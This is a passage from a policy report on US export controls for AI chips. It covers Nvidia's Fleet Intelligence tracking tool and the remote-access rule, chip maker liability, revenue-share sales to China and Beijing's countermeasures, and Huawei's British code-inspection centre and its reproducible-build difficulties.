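In mid-November the Commerce Department also closed a gap in the rules. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in Malaysia, for example. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using remote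 access to get around the restrictions on physical shipments.

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

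989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre could thus reach the threshold by renting about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. Linked data centres count together towards it. The rule also applies when an operator repurposes chips it already has. Data centres that were above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies.

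Fleet Intelligence cannot show who is renting a chip, so for that Nvidia depends on the cloud company's customer records.

Nvidia announced its new requirement eleven days after the rule took effect and a day before Huang's first session with Congress. The hearings were already scheduled, and the company presumably wanted to have something to offer lawmakers.

Huang's account became more careful during that week. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later, in his written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson also noticed that Huang had dropped an explicit assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws. A later finding that Megaspeed diverted chips would contradict the House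 statement but not necessarily the Senate testimony.

At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had built the chips into servers and sold them. The final users were often not Nvidia's customers, he said, so it was hard to know who they were. He also said that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. In his written statement, he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

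### When a chip maker is liable

Penalties under US export law depend on what a company knew. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if nobody intended to break the law. The maximum per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was just under $375,000 in 2025. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

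Nvidia is not automatically liable for every smuggled chip. If it lawfully sells to a server manufacturer, and a later buyer sends the server to China, the later buyer has made the illegal export. Nvidia's liability then depends mainly on what it knew. The remote-access rule has a knowledge test, and the general regulations forbid anyone to sell, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

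The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and the authorities can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Commerce publishes a list of red flags, such as a buyer whose business does not fit the product, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a freight company named as the final destination. For AI chips, another red flag is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run them. A company that sees a red flag has to look into it before going ahead.

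That is why senators care what the government told Nvidia. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang defends Nvidia by saying it did not know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the company had heard about Megaspeed. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", which is close to the legal test.

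Past penalties vary widely with the company's conduct. In 2024 BIS fined the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries $500,000 for 74 unlicensed shipments, worth $17.1 million, to a blacklisted Chinese company. The fine was about 3% of the shipments' value. A data-entry error had caused the violation, and GlobalFoundries reported it voluntarily. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about 27% of its roughly $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei. Seagate had kept selling after its two main competitors stopped. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to civil and criminal penalties totaling more than $140 million.

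These sums are modest for a company of Nvidia's size, but the legal maximum can be large because it grows with the value of the sales. If BIS found that $1 billion of exports had needed licences that Nvidia did not have, the maximum would be $2 billion. Losing permission to export would probably hurt Nvidia even more. The political damage from Megaspeed came before anyone had proved a violation.

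### Why monitoring cuts both ways

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has enrolled 2,000 GPUs in Nvidia's tracking tool, and 300 of them stop reporting. The cause may well be innocent, but Nvidia's own servers now hold a dated record of the gap, which Nvidia might never have heard about without the tool.

If Nvidia asks for an explanation of a gap in the tracking data, checks serial numbers on site and holds back the next shipment until it is satisfied, its records are good evidence of diligence. If it accepts a vague answer and ships another 500 GPUs, the same records could help a prosecutor show that it was aware of a high probability of diversion. It would also have to consider whether it could lawfully keep servicing the missing chips. Someone would have to follow up on every unexplained gap, and there would be many in a fleet of 100,000 chips, because chips break, move and lose their connections.

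A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Nvidia not to collect the data. That advice was easier to defend when location checks seemed impractical. Now that Nvidia has a working tool, choosing not to use it on risky customers could look like deliberate avoidance of knowledge.

A legal safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it has taken specified steps, would change this calculation. Export law already treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine, but the reduction is at the regulator's discretion. A safe harbour for chip monitoring could exempt a maker from civil penalties for a customer's diversion if the maker ran an approved check, reported unexplained failures within, say, ten days, and stopped supplying the customer until the matter was resolved. It should not cover wilful violations or makers that ignored the alerts.

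Under such a rule, finding a smuggled chip would reduce Nvidia's legal risk. Chip makers would also have a strong commercial interest in how the law defined an approved check. If it named Fleet Intelligence, or set requirements that only Fleet Intelligence met, competitors would have to copy Nvidia's design or go without the liability protection. A published specification that any maker's tool could meet would avoid this, and would be a natural place to introduce a neutral interface.

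### What Nvidia gains by owning the tool

Nvidia collects fault data from across its customers' fleets and plans to use it to predict failures. No single customer or competitor could assemble such a record. Nvidia describes this data as anonymous, but the individual dashboards also show how heavily each customer uses its chips. That information is useful to Nvidia, which both sells the chips and runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. A neocloud that competes with DGX Cloud might prefer someone else to hold the usage data.

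The tool also ties customers a little more closely to Nvidia. Once technicians have built their alerts and repair routines around it, a customer switching to AMD's chips has to replace those too. This lock-in is minor compared with that of Nvidia's programming software, but Nvidia no longer has to persuade non-US neoclouds to accept the tool.

The larger advantage may be with regulators. BIS audits are to use the tool's records, so officials will learn to ask for whatever Fleet Intelligence reports. The practice could spread through resellers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new rules will slow sales to honest customers, but he said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped get customers approved (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If Commerce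 began to give weight to such promises, AMD would need an equivalent tool, and Nvidia's choices about what to measure would become the de facto standard.

The table compares the present tool with what a neutral interface would require.

| Part of the system | Fleet Intelligence | Neutral verification interface |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Nvidia's open-source agent | A common format for every maker's chips |
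| Proof of identity | The chip signs and Nvidia's service checks | The chip signs and any authorised inspector can check |
| Reference values for firmware | Nvidia produces and applies them | The maker publishes them and outsiders review the code |
| Location | Customers' labels, reportedly with latency data | Measurements by servers that no maker controls |
| Records | Nvidia's cloud, with a period the customer can change | An independent custodian, with a fixed minimum period |
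| Chips covered | Nvidia's only | All makers' chips |

Some of these changes would be small concessions for Nvidia. It has already published the agent, and it could give inspectors the certificates and reference values they need to check signatures themselves. An outside review of the firmware would be a much larger concession, as it would be for any maker with closed code. Nvidia would also give up its privileged view of customers' fleets and its head start with regulators.

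### What a neutral interface would relieve it of

In return, Nvidia would no longer be the only maker policing its customers. A neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can currently look for chips from a company that does not require it. If every maker's chips were subject to the same checks, avoiding monitoring would no longer be a reason to choose AMD or Huawei. This is probably the best commercial argument for advocates of a neutral interface to make to Nvidia, and it gets stronger as Nvidia's own requirements get stricter.

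A common interface might also help Nvidia in countries that refuse Fleet Intelligence, since their governments could help choose who runs it.

The relief from liability would be less complete. If an independent body received and investigated the alerts, Nvidia would have fewer facts to act on and less reason to hide any. But the body would have to tell Nvidia about a confirmed diversion, or Nvidia might go on supplying the smuggler. Once told, Nvidia would have knowledge in the legal sense, though it would have received a finding instead of thousands of ambiguous signals.

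Nvidia has already agreed to some outside scrutiny under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Nvidia and five other companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the exact scope of the audits was still open in early December.

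An audit of internal controls would normally test whether a company follows its own procedures. If the standards extend to export compliance, which is not yet clear, an auditor could check how Nvidia responded to each alert in a sample from Fleet Intelligence. That would make the tool more credible to US policymakers while leaving Nvidia in control of it.

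## Chip sales to China and the price of market access

Monitoring that makes Nvidia more credible in Washington can also make its chips harder to sell in China, where the government is suspicious of tracking. Between April 2025 and December 2026, Nvidia and AMD accepted a series of US conditions, including handing over part of the revenue, in return for permission to sell AI chips to Chinese companies. They sold much less than they had hoped, largely because Beijing limited what those companies could import.

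### From a ban to a share of the revenue

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper-generation chip, to stay within the limits, and AMD designed the MI308 for the same purpose. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would also require a licence.

There was no grace period, so Nvidia, which had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy. The charge was $1 billion smaller than Nvidia had warned in April, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025), but the company expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales the following quarter.

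AMD reported net charges of about $440 million on the MI308 for 2025, after reversing about $360 million in the fourth quarter. The original charges were therefore roughly $800 million.

In August 2025 the US government granted licences for the H20, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The legal basis was questionable, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government published no rule for the arrangement at the time. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under these licences, so the government's share would be about $9 million. AMD earned more, with about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the fourth quarter, nearly 4% of its $10.27 billion total revenue (Sun, 2026, *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue*).

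In December 2025, after trade talks with China, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. The US share rose to 25% and is now collected as a tariff. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, the chips travel from Taiwan to a testing laboratory in the United States before they go to China, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the United States.

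The rule also required exporters to certify that their Chinese sales would not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Exporters had to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

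Nvidia had lobbied for months for these terms, which suggests that a chip maker will give up a quarter of the revenue and report on its customers to enter a large market. But the conditions involved money, logistics and paperwork. Nvidia did not have to add anything to the H200 or open its firmware, so the case is weaker evidence of what it would do if a government asked for either.

### Beijing's response

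On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that the chip did, and published its "no backdoors" post within days.

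Chinese authorities then put pressure on buyers. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Security may not have been the only reason. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said in July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and Chinese leaders reportedly found this insulting.

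In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had gone further by requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covered AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's.

China's antitrust regulators also made preliminary findings against Nvidia over its compliance with US export controls, which had required it to offer weaker products in China, according to a summary of Nvidia's annual report (Game Industry Library, 2026). Nvidia could therefore face penalties in China for obeying US law.

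Beijing directly controlled the quantity of H200 purchases. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Tang and Tran describe reports that officials sometimes made approval conditional on also buying Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

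By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Their US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of the chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Chinese officials had also told companies to use the H200s for training models and to prefer domestic processors for inference, the running of finished models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

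### What the companies actually sold

The sums were small compared with what Nvidia had once expected. In the financial year before the H20 ban, its revenue from China and Hong Kong was about $17 billion, or 13% of its total. In May 2025, it told investors that the Chinese market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

| Period | Chip | Sales |
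|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement |
| August 2025 to early 2026 | Nvidia H20 | About $60 million under the new licences |
| October to December 2025 | AMD MI308 | About $390 million |
| January to March 2026 | AMD MI308 | About $100 million forecast |
| May to July 2026 | Nvidia H200 | Less than $890 million |
| August to October 2026 | Nvidia's licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion |

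The AMD forecast comes from MarketBeat (2026), which adds that the company assumed no further MI308 sales to China after that quarter. Asked about the Chinese market in February, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said, "We're still waiting." *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data-centre revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of that, if any, came from AI chips sold to China.

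The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts the first H200 sales, from May to July 2026, at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. Sales then rose, but on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and its interim chief executive at the time, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

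Her statement matters more than the accompanying forecast, because Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre computing sales out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that forecast covered. This time it said it had stopped selling them.

Beijing's limits are one likely reason Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China. In early November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. American politics may be another reason. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's new management as clearly more cautious about China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

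Nvidia can do without the licensed sales. Even the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, and revenue had doubled in a year. With this growth, Nvidia has less reason than it had in early 2025 to accept an unwelcome interface in return for access to the Chinese market. The unsold stock is a more immediate problem, because Nvidia may face another write-down if it still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong and cannot sell them elsewhere.

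Demand for Nvidia's products in China remains strong. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders may not become sales, since Beijing had told companies to stop buying a similar card a year earlier. If the cards are delivered, they will bring in far more revenue than the licensed H200s did. The orders also point to a loophole in any verification scheme that covers only the most powerful chips, because a buyer could choose more of the weaker ones.

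### A feature that one government wants and the other fears

Tang and Tran find the licence conditions hard to audit once chips are in China. Shell companies can hide the real owner, and a buyer can move the chips after they arrive. If Nvidia added a location check to the H200 that reported to the US Commerce Department, American officials would have more reason to approve sales.

The Chinese regulator would then have proof that the chip contained the kind of function it had accused Nvidia of hiding. It could tell banks, telephone companies and government offices to avoid the chip, with a stronger argument than it had against the H20. The feature Nvidia had paid to add would therefore make a sale less likely, even though it improved the company's chances of a US licence.

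A chip maker that leaves out the verification check could still lose access to the Chinese market, because Washington could respond with a blanket ban. In 2025, talk of tracking in Congress gave the Chinese regulator grounds for a complaint, even though no bill had passed and the H20 had no known tracking function. A chip maker may therefore lose Chinese customers over a feature it has never built.

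Paperwork can have a similar effect. The H200 licences require sellers to find out who will use the chips, including remote users, and a Chinese company may not want an American supplier to have that information. Tang and Tran argue that such requirements make a country more worried about espionage and give it more reason to rely on its own computing. Each new monitoring requirement could therefore shorten how long American companies keep their influence over China's AI industry.

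### Whether joint inspection would reopen the market

An interface that both governments could inspect, and that Huawei's chips also carried, would address the specific complaint of July 2025. It would also give the US government a better way to check compliance with its licence conditions than a customer's written promise.

A neutral verification interface would not remove China's wish to replace foreign chips, which explains Beijing's decisions better than fear of hidden functions does. The rule for state-funded data centres excludes every foreign maker, including those the regulator has never accused of anything. The preference for Chinese chips in inference is also hard to explain by security alone. A backdoor would be at least as dangerous in training, when a company creates its most valuable models, but Beijing has allowed the H200 for training. The simpler explanation is that Chinese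 chips cannot yet match the H200 for training, so officials let in some chips that domestic makers could not supply.

The security worry may still be sincere, but some of it concerns supply, which inspecting chips cannot guarantee. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales without notice. A Chinese cloud company that has built its services around Nvidia's software has to plan for this happening again, even if inspectors prove that every H200 is free of backdoors.

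A joint interface could therefore give Nvidia much of the Chinese market only if it came with trade terms. For example, the United States could promise to license verified chips for a fixed number of years, and China could promise to approve imports up to an agreed quantity. Neither government was close to making such promises in December 2026. Congressional leaders had just agreed that the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

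An offer of market access in return for verification has its best chance while chips are scarce in China. By late October 2026, a mainland server with eight H200s had an asking price of more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a mainland university's procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Chinese AI companies badly want these chips and may press Beijing to admit more of them. That pressure will weaken as Huawei and other domestic makers increase production, so the offer would be worth more to both sides now than in five years.

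### Easier terms for more secure chips

Market access is easier to offer in countries that want American chips and have no comparable industry to protect. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes that BIS set export limits based on how well a chip resists smuggling and misuse. The proposal amends a US licence exception that let each company in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence. For countries with a higher risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, Burga would cut this allowance to 200 for ordinary chips but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

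A maker could qualify with a location check that was hard to defeat, or with a feature that made the chip much less useful for prohibited work. BIS would certify each chip model once, and the maker would have to prove that its security worked. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud providers adopted the standard and now advertise it.

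Burga's figures value the full allowance at $42.5 million, or $25,000 a chip. The certificate would be worth 1,500 extra chips per buyer each year:

1,500 × $25,000 = $37.5 million

At Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8%, that revenue gives about $28 million in gross profit. This would cover a security feature costing up to about $16,500 for each of the 1,700 chips. The feature would presumably cost much less, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to build it for these buyers.

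The allowance has two weaknesses as a model for a neutral interface. First, the US government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the regulation that contained it, though the licence requirements introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries would be a natural place for a new exception. Second, Nvidia could turn its own tool into the entry requirement. A published specification would prevent this, as it would with a safe harbour.

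The other weakness is that Burga's proposal deliberately excludes China, because a determined state might defeat the security features. A treaty with physical inspections might resolve this concern, but the proposal itself would not open the Chinese market. It would also tighten the rules for ordinary chips and leave those for secure chips unchanged, so by making secure chips a company would be protecting sales it already had.

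### What reopened Chinese sales could pay for

Whether reopened sales to China would cover the cost of verification depends heavily on how many chips have to carry the feature. After a 25% tariff on the full sale price, Nvidia's 74.8% gross margin would leave about 50 cents of each dollar of reopened sales to pay for verification. If only the chips for China carried the feature, that would be $12,450 on a $25,000 chip, and Nvidia could easily afford even expensive hardware.

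A treaty would probably require the interface on Nvidia's other data-centre chips as well. The company's latest quarter implies annual data-centre revenue of about $430 billion. Morgan Stanley's rack prices work out at roughly $56,000 per GPU for the previous generation and $108,000 for the current one, so Nvidia might sell somewhere between 4 and 8 million GPUs a year. With 6 million, including those for China, the calculation is:

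reopened sales needed = cost per chip × 6 million ÷ 0.498

| Added cost per chip | Annual cost on 6 million chips | Reopened Chinese sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $1,000 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| $5,400 | $32.4 billion | $65 billion |

The last row uses the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guessed buyers would tolerate under regulation. Even the whole Chinese market, which Nvidia estimates at nearly $50 billion, would not cover that increase. Continued sales of $2.4 billion of licensed chips every quarter would earn Nvidia enough to cover about $800 per chip. That might pay for firmware or a cheap security block, but probably not for a sealed enclosure around every processor.

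These rough figures assume that Nvidia absorbs the whole cost and that every Chinese sale is an extra sale. The second assumption is plausible for the H200s already waiting in Hong Kong, since American data centres are retiring that model. It is less plausible for new chips, which Nvidia might otherwise sell to an American cloud company without paying the tariff. When TSMC's capacity limits Nvidia's output, access to China is worth much less than the revenue suggests.

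## Huawei's experience of foreign inspection and its position in AI chips

Beijing's preference for domestic chips benefits Huawei most. Its Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, so an agreement that covered only American chips would be of little use. Huawei also has experience of foreign inspection. From 2010 it let security-cleared British staff examine the source code of its telephone network equipment so that it could keep selling it in Britain. Nvidia has made no comparable concession on its firmware.

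### The evaluation centre at Banbury

In 2005 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, signed a contract with Huawei for part of a £10 billion network upgrade. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's parliamentary inquiry, *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). British intelligence worried that the Chinese state might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. When other British operators began buying from Huawei, the government asked the company to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

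Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British nationals with security clearance. The director was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and controlled the budget and hiring. No manager in China had a say in the technical staff's pay or promotion.

Huawei had a commercial reason to accept inspection in Britain. In 2012 Australia kept it out of a national broadband project, and a US congressional committee called its equipment a security risk. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee thought cooperation there could help Huawei prove itself to other foreign governments. Even so, some senior Huawei staff tried to reduce the cost of the requirements.

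The committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. The UK National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), rejected the idea for practical reasons. Huawei employees could see the company's code and talk to its engineers, while outsiders would be restricted by the non-disclosure agreements Huawei had with hundreds of suppliers. Taxpayers might also have become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ had placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

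The review proposed an Oversight Board instead, which began work in 2014. The board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and telephone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) sets out its rules. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if they disagreed. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security, and it reviewed the technical competence of HCSEC's staff each year. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering, and the government paid for that audit.

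The inspectors could read source code, request hardware, consult Huawei's internal database of defects and test equipment on copies of British operators' networks. From 2012 they reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For flaws of national significance, however, Britain could delay giving Huawei the full details while it protected its own networks. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

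That exception would worry any chip maker. Huawei sold equipment in about 140 countries, so an unrepaired flaw known to GCHQ could have been useful for spying elsewhere. There is no evidence that Britain used one in this way. But Chinese negotiators would remember the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed in 2014 that GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency, had broken into Huawei's servers.

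### Matching the inspected code to the deployed code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary code that machines run. Inspectors at Banbury read Huawei's source code, but to check that it matched the binaries running on British networks, they had to compile it themselves and compare the result with what Huawei had shipped. The two could differ in harmless ways, such as a date stamp, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

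The centre first tried this in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The inspectors then found that Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same product twice. Some of the compilers were obsolete, some gave different output on each run, and the build machines contained leftovers from earlier work.

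The Oversight Board's reports record the progress:

| Year examined | Products evaluated | Code matching | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product could be built repeatably | Only "limited assurance" possible |
| 2018 | 39 | Tests of four products incomplete | "Serious and systematic defects" in engineering |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight product builds verified | Limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight product builds, as planned | Specific faults repaired, but no overall improvement in quality |

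The first success had little practical value. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have. The eight builds verified in 2019 were more useful, but Huawei had produced them as a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted Huawei's normal process to produce matching builds, and doubted that the company would keep up the special effort.

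Custom versions made inspection harder. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. Huawei said all five came from one global product line but gave the inspectors no evidence, so the inspectors could not rely on anyone else's examination.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) also points out that a match shows only that inspectors read the right code, which may still be full of mistakes. By then the inspectors had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in a single year. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

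The same problem would arise with an AI chip's firmware. If a chip attests that it runs version 4.2, inspectors who have read that version's source code still need to show that the binary on the chip was built from it. The firmware is probably much smaller than a mobile network's software, so this should be easier. Still, Huawei and a cooperative government needed about eight years to get from the first attempt to eight verified builds. A treaty could avoid much of this delay by requiring repeatable builds and a single firmware version for all customers as conditions for accepting a chip for inspection.

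### What inspection gained for Huawei, and what it cost

Huawei kept its access to British networks for almost ten years after the centre opened. Inspection probably explains only part of this, because BT had signed its contract with Huawei five years before the centre opened. Using the centre was also voluntary at first, and in 2013 two of the five operators that bought from Huawei did not use it.

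The British government published detailed criticism of Huawei's engineering every year. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for the money. Huawei's competitors did not have to publish comparable findings about their code, so nobody could tell from the reports whether Huawei's was unusually bad. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called for higher common standards of security evaluation across the industry. A supplier that already undergoes inspection has an interest in seeing its rivals inspected too, and a neutral verification interface would provide that.

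Huawei (2019) also presented the report as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors. The inspectors had found no sign of state interference, but they could not rule out a backdoor because they could not yet show that the code they had read was the code in use. Huawei could still use the highly critical report in its marketing, and another maker might value an inspection for the same reason.

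Inspection did not protect Huawei from American trade restrictions. In May 2019 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American goods and technology to listed organisations. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, including the evaluation centre, which then had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. Huawei began replacing American components in its products, so the inspectors also had to examine unfamiliar hardware.

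In January 2020 Britain's rules for high-risk suppliers still let operators use Huawei's equipment under certain conditions, which included the centre's continued work. In May, the United States tightened its controls to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for some products once Huawei had to change the chips inside them. On 14 July Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. American diplomatic pressure probably contributed, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) attributes the NCSC's new advice to the effect of the sanctions.

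Huawei could reasonably conclude that one country's inspectors cannot protect it from another country's sanctions. An AI treaty would differ in that the United States would be a party to it. China could therefore ask Washington to promise not to use sanctions to cut off the supply of inspected chips or their parts. Without that promise, a new sanction could force Huawei to redesign a chip and put it through inspection again.

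### Huawei's AI chip business in 2026

In telecoms Huawei needed foreign customers, but its AI chips have a large market at home. *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and model developers looking for domestic hardware for both training and inference. Beijing's limits on foreign chips add to this demand. Huawei therefore does not need an inspector's approval to find buyers.

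Huawei's main constraint is manufacturing. US export controls prevent it from using the most advanced factories, such as TSMC's, so it depends largely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker chips into one system. Its Ascend 950 "supernode" can combine up to 8,192 chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

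Huawei is also speeding up its product releases. The Russian trade publisher Открытые системы reports in *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) that the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training and generating output, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei says each Ascend 960 chip is about twice as good as its predecessor.

Huawei wants to replace Nvidia in China and compete with it abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt among the markets it is exploring. For now, though, every chip it sells to Malaysia leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules. An inspection certificate would not remove that risk unless the US government agreed to accept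 inspected chips.

Market access is therefore a weak incentive for Huawei today. It should become stronger as production grows and the company has chips to spare for export. Nvidia's prospects in China will probably shrink over the same period, which makes it harder for negotiators to offer both companies access to each other's markets. Negotiators might have to agree on inspection now in return for export rights that Huawei would use several years later.

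A neutral interface could also hurt Huawei in China. Official suspicion of Nvidia's chips helps Huawei win cautious customers. If the interface let Chinese inspectors examine those chips and they found no backdoors, Huawei would lose that advantage.

### Openness to developers and openness to inspectors

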